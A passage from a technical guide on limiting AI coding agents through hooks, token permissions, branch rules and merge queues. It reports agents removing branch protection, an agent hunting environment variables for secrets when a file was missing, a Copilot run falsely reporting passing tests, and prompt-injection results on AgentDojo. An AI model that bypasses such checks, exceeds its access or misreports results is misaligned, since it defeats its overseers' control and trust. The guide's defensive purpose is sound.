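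In one scenario, an agent adds a search feature that is vulnerable to SQL injection. The unit tests pass because none of them tests for it. FORGE blocks the push and reports which scan is missing. The scan finds the fault, the agent rewrites the query, and the push goes ahead after new scans pass. A second rule blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines await a scan, so that faults are found sooner after the edit that caused them.

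Palumbo and colleagues present the push gate through worked scenarios and don't measure how often it succeeds, but they did test FORGE on other tasks. In a multi-agent medical research system, agents made 40 unapproved requests to a drug database in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and every final answer was correct either way. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, which would be a serious drawback in daily work. A push gate with three scans might reduce task completion much less, but it would still depend on the quality of the scanners and on a complete list of the tools that can edit or push.

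*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a tool-call hook that acts earlier, when an agent lists the outside packages a project needs. YUL looks up each package in its public registry. If the agent names an old version or a package that doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and explains what to change. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 60 tasks, running each task three times with the hook and three times without it.

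| Agent | Runs with an old version, without YUL | Runs that YUL corrected, of those that began with an old version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 of 146 (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 of 139 (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The paper describes YUL as a guarantee against old versions, but five runs still ended with an old version. Two of them used a form of declaration that YUL could not read, and one kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek mistook YUL's message for a planted instruction. OpenCode had shown the message as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat them as the user's. Claude never voiced the same suspicion, but the two setups used different models, so the way the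 message was presented may not explain the difference.

These corrections support tupe12334's experience that a refusal often leads an agent to fix the problem. They are also a reason to word refusals carefully, so that each message names the team's rule, the fault and the next step.

### Setting up the local and server checks

Local hooks are worth keeping because they give an agent an answer within seconds, while it is still working on the code. The server then has to repeat every check that matters. A team can set this up in five steps:

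1. Limit the hooks to quick work, because slow hooks give people and agents more reason to skip them.
2. Put the checks in one script or configuration file, and have both the hooks and CI run it. A change that passes locally should then normally pass on the server.
3. Add a tool-call hook that refuses `--no-verify`, and keep its settings where the agent can't write. Ask the agent to make a commit with the flag in a scratch repository, and confirm that the hook refuses it.
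4. Tell the agent what to do when a hook is wrong. It should report the problem to a person or propose a repair in a separate pull request, and leave the commit until someone answers.
5. Run all the checks again in CI on every pull request. Teams that manage their hooks with the program called pre-commit can use `pre-commit run --all-files`. By default, this leaves out commit-msg and pre-push hooks, so those checks need their own CI steps. Make each CI job a required check.

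## Choosing the agent's account and token permissions

A required check constrains an agent only if the agent's credentials don't let it remove the rule or report the check's result itself. The team therefore has to first find every credential the agent can already use, then give the agent its own identity, and then grant that identity one permission at a time. The order matters because limiting the agent's token achieves little if the agent can still use an administrator's login stored on the same disk.

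### List every credential within reach

An agent on a developer's laptop normally runs as the developer, with access to the same files and logins. Someone should check each of these places from inside the environment where the agent runs:

| Place | What to look for | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line logins | A stored GitHub login or password | `gh auth status`, and `git config --show-origin --get-all credential.helper` |
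| SSH keys | Keys that can push code as a person | `ssh-add -l`, and the `.ssh` folder |
| Environment variables | Tokens that every program in the session can read | `compgen -e` in Bash, which prints names without values |
| Saved agent settings | Passwords inside approved commands, memory files and transcripts | Folders such as `.claude/`, `.cursor/` and `.gemini/` |
| Connected services | Tokens that MCP connections use for the agent | The agent's MCP settings |
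| Browser | A profile signed in to GitHub that the agent can control | The agent's browser settings |
| CI | Secrets that a workflow, the file defining a CI run, passes to the agent's job | The workflow files and the repository's list of secrets |

For each credential, the team should note whose it is, what it allows and whether the agent needs it. Adding a better credential does not remove the old one. For instance, GitHub's command-line tool uses a token in the `GH_TOKEN` variable ahead of a stored login, but the stored login stays usable until someone runs `gh auth logout`. An SSH key attached to a person's account allows pushes to every repository that person can write to, but it doesn't allow approving pull requests or editing branch rules.

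Giving the agent a fresh environment is usually easier than removing existing credentials from a developer's laptop. The team can run the agent in a container, or under a separate user account on the machine, with no access to the developer's home folder and the new token as its only credential.

### How secrets collect in an agent's files

If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The application security company Apiiro counted 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. It found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of those with such a file. The secrets included database passwords, an administrator's cloud key and dozens of root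 logins to servers.

Published software packages can contain the file too. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the AI security company Lakera, describes a search of npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and that 33 of the files contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a higher share than Apiiro's, but from a much smaller and different collection.

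Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro that Git ignores the file when Claude creates it, so people must have created and committed these copies by hand. Apiiro explains that the ignore rule goes into the developer's personal Git settings and isn't copied with the project. It therefore doesn't protect a clone on another machine or a file that someone has already committed. Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets. Cybernews does not explain why the total of 1,105 is below 1,994. Co-authorship doesn't establish who created the file, but it makes human error alone less likely as a general explanation.

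Secret scanners such as gitleaks and TruffleHog look for recognisable key formats, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which looks like any other word. Even after a clean scan, someone has to read the saved commands and delete those that contain secrets. They also have to replace the exposed credentials, because deleting a secret from the current file leaves it in the Git history and in other people's clones.

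People also direct agents to secrets the agents don't need. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. A quality assurance engineer asked an agent to examine proposed changes, and the project's instructions sent it for a GitLab token to a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for two other business systems. The agent read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the agent retrieved all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords.

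If the GitLab token had been in its own file and nothing else had been in the environment, the missing file would have caused an error instead of a leak. Cybernews suggests replacing passwords in commands with environment variables that refer to a secrets manager. That keeps the passwords out of the saved settings, but an agent that can read the variable may still obtain the password. If the agent must use a service without seeing the password, a separate program has to hold the password and make the request.

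In NordLayer's second case, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an employee's agent from internal pages in Confluence, a documentation platform. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and it did. The block applied only to the connection, and the employee's account could still open the pages. A limit on the account or token applies no matter which tool makes the request.

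### Give the agent its own identity

| Credential | What it reaches | Lifetime | Who appears in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's login through an OAuth app | Everything the person can reach, within broad scopes | Until the person revokes it | The person |
| Classic personal token | Everything the person can reach, within broad scopes | No expiry required | The person |
| Fine-grained personal token | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them, with separate permissions | Up to 366 days by default in an organisation | The token's owner |
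| GitHub App installation token | Chosen repositories and permissions | One hour | The app |
| CI job token | The repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends | GitHub Actions |
| GitLab service account | The groups and projects it joins | Set on each of its tokens | The service account |
| GitLab project token | One project, with a chosen role and scopes | 365 days unless someone sets a shorter period | A bot user |

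An OAuth app is a program, such as a command-line tool, that a person authorises to act for them. A login through one is the worst choice for an agent, as Bashi's shared administrator account showed. Classic tokens are little better. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as a replacement, with over 50 permissions that a team can set separately to no access, read, or read and write. These tokens originally had to expire, but they can now last indefinitely unless a policy limits their lifetime. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives the default limit as 366 days.

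A personal access token can never do more than its owner, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. A token with narrow permissions from an administrator's account can't edit branch rules, but GitHub still attributes the agent's actions to the administrator. If the token comes from a separate account with only write access, GitHub attributes the actions to that account, and a mistake in the token's permissions can't give the agent administrator rights. Organisation owners can also require approval for fine-grained tokens and block classic ones.

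GitHub recommends a GitHub App for long-lived integrations. An app uses no paid seat and keeps working after the person who installed it leaves. It can also act on a person's behalf with a user token, which expires after eight hours if the team keeps GitHub's recommended setting. GitHub then records both the app and the person. An agent that works alone does not need a user token.

In Dashecorp's practical guide to getting an installation token, a program uses the app's long-lived private key to sign a credential that lasts 10 minutes, then exchanges that credential for the one-hour token. Dashecorp's design lets the agent read the private key itself, which removes much of the benefit of a short-lived token, because anyone with the key can keep requesting new tokens with every permission the app has. A small service outside the agent's environment should keep the key and give the agent only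 the one-hour token. GitHub also lets the service limit each token to particular repositories and a subset of the app's permissions.

On GitLab, a project token suits an agent that works in one project. According to GitLab's *Project access tokens*, creating a token creates a bot user, and the agent's contributions appear under the bot's name. The Developer role is normally enough to push a branch and open a merge request, while a Maintainer can change the project's branch rules. Project tokens require a paid subscription on GitLab.com, but not on a company's own GitLab server.

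A service account suits an agent that works in several projects, because the team can add it to each project as it would a person. On the free tier of GitLab.com, each top-level group can have up to 100 service accounts, according to GitLab's *Service accounts API*. GitLab also has fine-grained personal access tokens, but its *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* lists operations that these tokens don't support, such as pushing container images.

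### Grant permissions one at a time

An agent that only proposes changes needs write access to two areas of a GitHub repository. The names below are the ones GitHub uses when someone creates an app or a fine-grained token:

| Permission | What it lets the agent do to the gates | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Contents (code) | With write access, push branches and also merge pull requests | Read and write |
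| Pull requests | With write access, open pull requests and also approve them | Read and write |
| Workflows | Change the files that define the CI checks | No access |
| Commit statuses | With write access, report that its own work passed | Read |
| Checks | With write access, create check results; personal tokens can't use this permission | Read, for an app |
| Actions (CI runs) | With write access, re-run or cancel runs and disable a workflow | Read |
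| Secrets | With write access, replace or delete the secrets that CI jobs use | No access |
| Administration | With write access, change or remove branch protection | No access |

GitHub has separate token permissions for Workflows and Contents, so an agent can push ordinary code without being able to edit the files in `.github/workflows`. But GitHub's ready-made link for creating a token to "Update code and open a pull request" includes write access to Workflows. In the template's description, GitHub suggests removing this permission if it isn't needed, and an agent that only proposes changes doesn't need it.

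An agent's token should never have the Administration permission. An older edition of GitHub's app documentation lists the requests this permission covers, including deleting a branch's protection and switching off enforcement for administrators, which Bashi's sessions did several times. Some other software does need the permission. For example, a backup product has to restore a repository's settings as well as its code, so Commvault's *Personal Access Token Permissions and User Roles for GitHub* calls for write access to both Administration and Commit statuses. Such a product should have its own credential, stored where the agent can't read it.

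The team should leave every other permission at no access and add one only when a task fails without it. If the task is a one-off, a person can often make the part of the change that needs the permission.

### What permissions cannot separate

Two of the permissions in the table allow both proposing a change and deciding on it. Opening a pull request requires write access to Pull requests. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, submitting a review, which can be an approval, requires the same access.

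Merging a pull request requires write access to Contents, the permission used for pushing, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*. Denying an agent access to Pull requests would therefore stop it from opening or approving pull requests, but not from merging them.

If the online shop gives its agent both permissions and main has no branch rules, the agent can open the sales-tax pull request and merge it immediately, or push straight to main. If main requires an approval and a passing test, GitHub blocks the merge until the pull request has both. The agent needs someone else's approval because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. It could still approve a pull request that another account opened, so the team has to decide separately whose review counts.

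After a colleague approves the tax change and the tests pass, the agent can merge it at any time. Some teams want this because nobody has to return to merge it manually. A team that wants a person to decide when to merge has to limit who can update main, which requires a branch rule rather than a token permission.

If a team lets an agent merge, the agent should specify the head commit that the reviewer approved, so that GitHub refuses the merge if the head has changed. GitHub also has a newer method that performs merges in the background. It accepts the request before checking the branch rules, so the agent must look up the result before reporting that the change has merged. For a stacked pull request, one such request also merges every pull request below it.

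### Limit the CI job token

Agents also run inside CI, often to review pull requests or sort incoming issues. For each job, GitHub creates a `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which is an installation token for an app that GitHub adds to the repository. The token is limited to that repository and expires when the job ends. A job on GitHub-hosted runners can last at most six hours.

The job token's default permissions depend on a repository or organisation setting. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*, from an older server edition, describes a permissive default that includes write access to pull requests and commit statuses, and a restricted default that gives no access to either. When GitHub (2021) introduced permission settings for individual workflows, the token could write to many parts of a repository by default, so the setting is worth checking in older repositories.

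Each workflow should also declare what it needs. These lines suit an agent that reads code and comments on pull requests:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

GitHub sets every permission missing from the list to no access, except for basic metadata. This job can't push code, merge a pull request or set a commit status.

A workflow can request more permissions than the repository's restricted default allows, which is another reason to withhold the Workflows permission. However, according to the unofficial guide *GitHub API Tokens*, no combination of permissions lets a job token remove branch protection.

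Write access to pull requests could let a job approve one, so GitHub has a separate setting called "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". It is in the Actions settings of the repository and of the organisation, and the team should leave it off. This also stops jobs from creating pull requests, so a CI job that needs to open them should use an app token instead.

An app token also lets an agent's pushes start the usual tests. *GITHUB_TOKEN*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, explains that most events caused by the job token don't start another workflow. If an agent pushes a branch with the job token, the tests may never start, and a pull request that requires them stays blocked.

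*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found 9,265 workflows that currently use or configure a coding agent. Among those triggered by issues or comments, 85% restricted who could trigger the agent, but only 19% declared the token's permissions. Workflows that ran on a schedule or that someone started by hand more often declared permissions than restricted who could trigger the agent.

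The 19% probably understates how many of these tokens are limited. A workflow that doesn't declare permissions uses the repository's default, which may be restricted but doesn't appear in the files the study examined. But a reviewer can't tell from such a file what the agent may do, and a later change to the default could give the agent more access without any change to the workflow.

Restricting who can trigger an agent doesn't fully control what the agent reads. A trusted maintainer might ask it to handle an issue that a stranger wrote, and the stranger's text becomes part of its input. Narrow permissions limit the damage if that text misleads the agent.

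By the study's estimate, 38.4% of the agent workflows reviewed changes, 34.4% sorted issues, and only 5.7% implemented changes. Most of them could therefore probably work with read-only access to the code.

Ogenrwot and colleagues also found 327 agent workflows that used `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can expose a repository's secrets to a workflow started from someone else's copy of the project. Only 55% of them restricted who could start the agent. The researchers inferred both the tasks and the restrictions from the workflow files, and they warn against treating these labels as a definitive security assessment. A team that finds this trigger in its repository should check which secrets the job receives and remove any it doesn't use.

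### Let a service push for the agent

A team can avoid giving the agent a write credential. The agent edits files and commits locally, and a separate service pushes the commits to a branch and opens the pull request. GitHub's permissions combine these powers with approving and merging, so the service's token could do those too, but the agent can request only the actions the service offers. The service can also refuse to push changes to workflow files or to push to the wrong branch.

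GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a ready-made version of this design. By default, when Copilot pushes a change, CI doesn't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub asks that person to inspect the change first, because CI jobs may have access to sensitive secrets. The person who asked Copilot for the pull request can approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access to the repository.

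The agent gets no CI results until someone approves the run. The team can turn off this approval requirement, which makes sense if the test jobs use no secrets and have a read-only token. If the same workflows can deploy the product or reach customer data, the delay is worth accepting.

A service between the agent and the repository can run its own checks. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes scans that first covered Copilot and now also cover other companies' agents on GitHub. The scans check for security flaws in the new code, known vulnerabilities in added packages, and leaked secrets. The agent tries to fix any problems before it finalises the pull request. These scans are on by default but don't replace required checks.

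GitHub Agentic Workflows applies a similar separation inside CI. A team writes the agent's task in a Markdown file and lists the outputs it permits, such as a comment or a pull request. The agent's job has read access, and a separate job produces the permitted outputs. In the data from Ogenrwot and colleagues, GitHub Agentic Workflows rose from 0.4% of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 26.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

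A team that builds its own service has to maintain it and protect the service's credential. The service should offer only a few fixed actions, because if it forwards whatever requests the agent writes, the agent has the service's full permissions.

### What narrow tokens cost

Creating a fine-grained token takes a few minutes, though in some organisations the token can read only public resources until an administrator approves it. A GitHub App takes more work, because someone has to register it, store its key and run the program that requests tokens. Most of that work happens once, since the team can install the same app on other repositories. The app's tokens expire after an hour, so a longer agent session needs a way to get a new one, or it will fail partway through a task.

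GitHub's fine-grained tokens have some limits. They don't work with the Checks API, so an agent may have to get its test results from the Actions run. They also don't work for an account that is only an outside collaborator on an organisation's repository. In that case, the team can make the agent's account a member of the organisation or use an app, either of which is safer than a classic token. One person can create only 50 fine-grained tokens, which may be too few for a team that makes a new one for every session.

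Without Workflows access, an agent will sometimes be unable to finish its work. For example, upgrading the project's programming language may require a new version number in a workflow file, and the agent can't push that edit. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions* warns that its merge service may also fail on pull requests that change workflow files if the service lacks this permission. If such changes are occasional, the agent can describe the edit in the pull request and a person can make it. If they come up every day, the team can create a second app with Workflows access, use it only for those tasks, and have a code owner review the files.

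An agent that is denied access may also look for another way to finish its task, as NordLayer's agent did when its configuration file was missing. A narrower token causes more denials, so the instructions should tell the agent to stop when this happens and report which permission it lacked. The team should repeat the credential inventory whenever it adds a tool, service or saved setting to the agent's environment.

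## Setting the rules on protected branches

The same token permission covers pushing to a working branch and merging into main, so only a branch rule can allow the first and block the second. A team can write the rule as classic branch protection or as a ruleset, and most settings work the same way in both. The order below suits a team starting with an unprotected branch.

### Require a pull request

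This rule makes GitHub refuse direct pushes to main. Otherwise, the agent could push its tax fix there before CI ran or reviewers saw the change.

A team can require pull requests without requiring approvals. The agent could then open a pull request and merge it alone, so the pull request requirement mainly provides a place to attach checks and reviews.

If the team wants a person to decide when to merge, it also needs the classic setting "Restrict who can push to matching branches". GitHub then accepts merges only from listed people, teams and apps, and the other requirements still apply to them. According to GitHub, administrators can always push to such a branch, even if they aren't on the list.

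### Require named checks

GitHub blocks a merge until every required check has passed. If someone tries to push the change anyway, the server returns an error such as `Required status check "ci-build" is failing`. The checks must pass on the latest commit, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, so a result from before the agent's last edit doesn't count. If no checks are required, anyone who can merge can ignore a CI failure.

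A check can become required only if it has completed successfully in the repository within the past seven days, so a new workflow has to run successfully once first. Each job also needs a name that no other workflow uses, because duplicate names can produce ambiguous results. The rule depends only on the check's result, so a badly built check can let broken work through.

Developers often merge agents' work without a full set of passing checks. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied pull requests made with Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex in public repositories with at least 100 stars, using data up to August 2025. They ranked developers by how many of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core and the rest as peripheral. They then looked at merges where the same developer had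 given the agent its task and merged the result.

| CI result at merge | Peripheral developers (5,319 pull requests) | Core developers (1,018 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| All checks passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Checks ran but did not all pass | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No checks ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

The columns add up to only 82% and 79%, and the paper doesn't explain the remainder. Even so, at least 39% of the peripheral developers' merges and 28% of the core developers' lacked a full pass. GitHub would have accepted some of these merges under a required-check rule, because the study counts skipped and neutral results as failures. The study also doesn't show which checks each project required.

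In one of the study's examples, a developer told Copilot that the CI build was failing on a change to Microsoft's Fluent UI. Copilot pushed another commit and replied that all tests were now passing, but CI failed again. After several more attempts, the developer merged the pull request with two integration checks still failing. The developer may have judged those failures unrelated to the change, but a rule requiring both checks to pass would have blocked the merge until someone resolved the failures.

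### Block force pushes and deletion

Classic branch protection blocks force pushes and deletions by default. A team that uses a ruleset should check that it has selected both rules, because without them anyone with write access could overwrite or delete the branch.

A force push can remove commits that colleagues have built on. Suppose a reviewer approved the tax fix at a particular commit, CI passed it, and a later force push to main replaced that commit with another. GitHub would still have the approval and the passing test for the old commit, but the code now on main would have been neither reviewed nor tested. Cynthia and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They may have missed some developers' edits to agents' code because force pushes had overwritten the history.

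An agent may still need to force push to its own working branch. When main has new commits, the agent can rebase, which rewrites its own commits to start from the latest version of main. Git then rejects an ordinary push because the old and new histories have diverged. An agent may also need to rewrite a commit to add a missing signature. Force pushing does little harm if nobody has reviewed the branch or started work from it. Once review has begun, the agent should merge main into its branch rather than rebase, so that the reviewed commits stay in place.

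A team can give all agent branches a prefix such as `agent/` and block force pushes to all other branches. The agent's instructions should specify `git push --force-with-lease`, which fails if the branch has changed on the server since the agent last fetched it.

### Bind administrators and empty the bypass list

Classic branch protection exempts administrators until the team turns on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Rulesets apply to administrators unless they are on the bypass list (Kaschimer, 2026, *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*). An administrator subject to these rules can't merge a pull request that has failing tests or lacks an approval, but can still edit the rules, as Bashi's agents did.

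The bypass list should start empty. An entry can name a role, a team or an app. A role is the riskiest because it exempts everyone who has that role now or gets it later, and an entry for the write role would exempt the agent. According to a configuration reference on Mintlify, an entry's mode can allow a bypass always or only on pull requests. The pull-request mode at least leaves a record of the change.

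Teams often make exceptions for automation. In the GitHub discussion *Can we have "Allow specified actors to bypass required status checks" settings?*, one user objects to having to give automation excessive administrator permissions so that it can push to main. Rulesets allow a narrower exception because each has its own bypass list. The team can put the required checks in a separate ruleset and exempt only the release app from it. The automation could also open a pull request, which needs no exception.

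Some merge services ask for much broader exemptions. Mergify, which runs merge queues, tells customers who use rulesets to exempt it from every ruleset on a queued branch. It reads GitHub's rules and converts them into its own merge conditions, but it doesn't handle every type of rule. A team that grants this exemption relies on Mergify to enforce the rules, so the agent must not be able to change Mergify's configuration or use its credential.

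### Choose which branches to cover

The rules should cover `main`, every branch that deploys automatically and every release branch. A pattern such as `release/**/*` covers future release branches too. GitHub can also restrict who creates branches that match a pattern, which matters if creating a release branch triggers a deployment. If deployments start from tags, the team needs a ruleset for those as well.

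Working branches should stay mostly unrestricted so that agents can save unfinished work. Stacks are harder to set rules for, as Bashi's quick merges showed. If a team builds a stack from ordinary branches, it can either protect every branch or check only the combined change before it enters main. The second option is reasonable when nothing deploys from the working branches and someone can realistically review the whole change at the end. With that option, reviewers also have to approve the combined version.

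Running CI only on the top pull request in a stack, which contains all the others, can save a lot of time. Graphite, which sells a merge queue that does this, says that testing five stacked pull requests in turn can take three hours instead of 30 minutes. But a pass on the top pull request doesn't show that the lower ones work without those above them, so a team that may want to release or revert them separately should test each one.

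### Classic protection and rulesets

Only one classic rule can apply to a branch, so when several patterns match, it can be hard to tell which rule is in effect. Up to 75 rulesets, GitHub's limit per repository, can apply together. Rulesets also combine with the classic rule, and the strictest version of each requirement applies.

In an example from GitHub's *About rulesets*, a ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews, while a classic rule on the same branch requires two reviews and a linear history (no merge commits). The branch then requires signed commits, a linear history and three reviews. A team can therefore add a ruleset before removing a classic rule, without weakening the branch's protection in between.

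Anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, so a colleague or auditor can inspect them without an administrator's login. Administrators can disable a ruleset without deleting it, so its existence doesn't prove that it is in force. GitHub's *About rulesets* also describes an "Evaluate" status, available to Enterprise customers, that shows what a ruleset would block if it were active. A few days in this status would reveal scripts that still push directly to main.

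Rulesets can also belong to the organisation instead of a single repository. Kaschimer gives the example of one ruleset covering 200 repositories. A repository's administrators can add stricter rules, but they can't loosen the organisation's rule by adding a weaker one, because the strictest version applies. A practitioner's guide by mammisaid adds that they can't remove the organisation's rule either. Changing it takes organisation-level permission, which a repository administrator doesn't automatically have.

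An organisation-wide ruleset would protect main even if an agent obtained a repository administrator's login, but not if the same login also owned the organisation, which is common in small companies. The team should check that its GitHub plan includes organisation-wide rulesets. If the ruleset selects repositories by name, the team should turn on the option that prevents renaming them.

### Keep the branch up to date or use a merge queue

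Suppose the shop's `tax` function returns pounds, so 20% tax on an £8.00 mug is 1.60. One agent changes the function to return pence and updates all the existing code and tests that use it. Another agent, working from the old version of main, adds a gift-wrapping page that calculates the total as `price + tax(price)`. Its test checks that the mug's total is £9.60, and it passes.

The changes are in different files, so Git finds no conflict. Each change passes all its tests alone. Once both are in main, the page adds 160 to 8.00 and charges £168.00 for the mug. Base Power's *Merge, Don’t Queue* calls this the "stale green" problem, because the tests passed against an older version of main.

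The setting "Require branches to be up to date before merging" prevents this. After the tax change merges, GitHub blocks the gift-wrapping pull request until its branch includes the new main. CI then runs again, and the test fails before the fault reaches main. The setting can slow merging. If ten pull requests are ready and CI takes half an hour, the last nine have to update and pass again one after another, which takes at least four and a half hours. Updating a branch can also cancel an approval, depending on the approval settings.

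A merge queue provides the same protection without manual updates. After a pull request passes its usual checks, someone with write access, possibly the agent, adds it to the queue. GitHub tests the tax change on the latest main and the gift-wrapping change on top of both. The second test fails, so only the tax change merges. GitHub itself uses a merge queue to ship hundreds of changes a day (GitHub, 2024).

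GitHub Actions workflows need an extra trigger to run in the queue:

```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
  merge_group:
```

Without the `merge_group` trigger, the required check never reports a result and the merge fails. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* also describes the setting "Require all queue entries to pass required checks". If it is off, only the final commit of a group has to pass. A broken change could then merge because a later one in the group repairs it, and reverting the later change would bring the fault back. The setting is worth turning on unless CI time is very scarce.

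A team that merges a few pull requests a day can manage with the up-to-date rule. A merge queue is worth adding when people or agents spend much of their time updating branches and waiting for tests.

### GitLab equivalents

GitLab splits these controls between the protected-branch settings and the merge request settings. The names of settings and the paid tiers that include them change, so a team should check this table against the documentation for its own version.

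| GitHub | GitLab | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Require a pull request | Set "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one" | "Allowed to merge" separately controls who can accept merge requests |
| Required checks | "Pipelines must succeed" | Applies to the whole pipeline (GitLab's term for a CI run) instead of named jobs, so a job that the configuration allows to fail doesn't block the merge |
| Block force pushes | Turn off "Allowed to force push" | Set for each protected branch |
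| Block deletion | Protect the branch | Maintainers can still delete it through the website or API |
| Bind administrators | Give the agent the Developer role | Maintainers can change the project's rules |
| Organisation-level ruleset | Protected branches set on the top-level group | Group owners control the rule; requires a paid tier |
| Up-to-date branch | Semi-linear or fast-forward merge method | Requires a rebase if the target branch has moved on |
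| Merge queue | Merge train | Requires a paid tier |

### An emergency procedure

An urgent security fix may have to go out while CI is broken or the only reviewer is asleep. Without a procedure for this, people will keep an administrator's login readily available, and an agent may gain access to it too.

The team should create a separate emergency account that can edit the organisation's rulesets. Two people should be able to use it, each with their own hardware security key, and nobody should ever sign in to it on a machine or browser that an agent can use. Approvals and required checks should be in separate rulesets, so that a person can waive one without the other. The procedure then has seven steps:

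1. Write down the reason, the pull request, the head commit and the requirement to waive, before changing anything.
2. Check that the normal route really is too slow. Phoning a second reviewer may take less time than changing a rule.
3. Sign in to the emergency account from a clean machine. Add a team that contains only this account to the bypass list of the one ruleset, in the mode that works only on pull requests.
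4. Confirm that the head commit hasn't changed, read each required check by name, and merge by hand.
5. Remove the team from the bypass list and sign out.
6. Ask a colleague to view the ruleset from an ordinary account and confirm that it is active. The colleague should also confirm with an administrator that the bypass list is empty.
7. Run the full tests on main and get the missing review by the next working day. Record both as late, and revert the change if either finds a serious fault.

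Adding one account to the bypass list is safer than disabling the ruleset, which would remove the rule for everyone, including any agent that merges while it is off. Agents can still help by preparing the fix, running tests and drafting the record. The procedure takes a person several minutes, so the team should rehearse it on a scratch repository. If the team needs the procedure every week, it should fix the slow tests or find another reviewer.

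### When agents merge faster than CI can test

Requiring tests before each merge may not work when agents produce thousands of changes a day. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's post of 13 October 2026 about replacing Git for its monorepo, the single repository that holds most of the company's code. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, average merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, which is roughly one every three seconds.

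Git had become a bottleneck. The main branch's history had reached almost 100 GB, and CI alone made about 25 million copies of the code a day. Seven people built a replacement called Scion and completed the move in five months. Scion's server handles commits and merges, and each machine fetches only the files it needs.

A conventional merge queue locks the whole repository while it decides what merges next. Anthropic found that this does not work when thousands of changes merge in parallel, so it does most automated testing between merge and deployment. Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts. Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic as saying that the people on Scion's team still review every change to that system, but now check its intent instead of reading every line. This describes the team's own code and may not apply to all 30,000 daily merges.

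Few teams are close to that volume. Bashi's 129 merges a week come to about 26 per working day, while a queue with a half-hour test run can handle 48 a day even if it tests one change at a time. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that customers created 40% more CI pipelines over the past year and pushed code 50% more often. Those increases are substantial, but far smaller than the twelvefold rise at Anthropic.

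Before giving up a queue, busier teams can speed it up by testing changes in parallel when they affect separate parts of a program. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* describes a queue that does this by working out which packages each change affects. A queue can also test changes in batches, though a failed batch then needs further work to find the fault.

The programmer Steve Yegge runs about forty agents on an online game and gets around 175 commits a day, with a build that takes half an hour. He first merged commits in batches of ten, but the queue grew to 166 changes. He then gave up on small batches and started merging 120 to 150 commits at once and sending agents to fix whatever broke.

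Danjou, in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, replies that this makes repairs more work. If a test fails before the merge, the queue can return the problem to the agent that made the change and still has its instructions. After a mass merge, new agents have to work out which change caused the failure and its purpose. Danjou sells merge queues, and the post doesn't measure the repair work, but the argument is sound for any team that needs a working main branch every day. A team developing a game can tolerate a broken main branch more easily than one running a shop that takes payments.

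If a team tests after merging, a commit can be in main without having passed any checks. The team then has to restrict its deployment credentials to get the protection that the branch rule used to provide. An agent may merge, but it must not be able to deploy, approve a deployment, or change the tests and settings that determine which version is ready. On GitHub, the team can keep deployment secrets in an environment (a named deployment target such as production) and require a person's approval before a job can use them. Other CI jobs on main should run without those secrets and with a read-only token, because they may be running untested code.

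Even then, some files need protection before the merge. Scion can control access to individual directories, and its review tool distinguishes a change to a comment from a change to sensitive logic. For private and internal repositories, GitHub offers a simpler control called a push ruleset, which blocks any push that changes listed files or folders. The team could list its deployment settings and the tests that guard a release. Push rulesets apply to every branch, so the people who maintain those files need a bypass, but the agent's account must not have one.

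## Making sure a passing check means the tests passed

If a branch rule requires a check called `test`, GitHub allows the merge once the right commit has a passing result with that name, whatever the job did. The shop's tax fix could meet the rule even if the tests never ran or the same change had weakened them. To prevent this, the team has to control who defines the job, who may report its result, which results count as passing and who can change the tests.

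### Who defines the job

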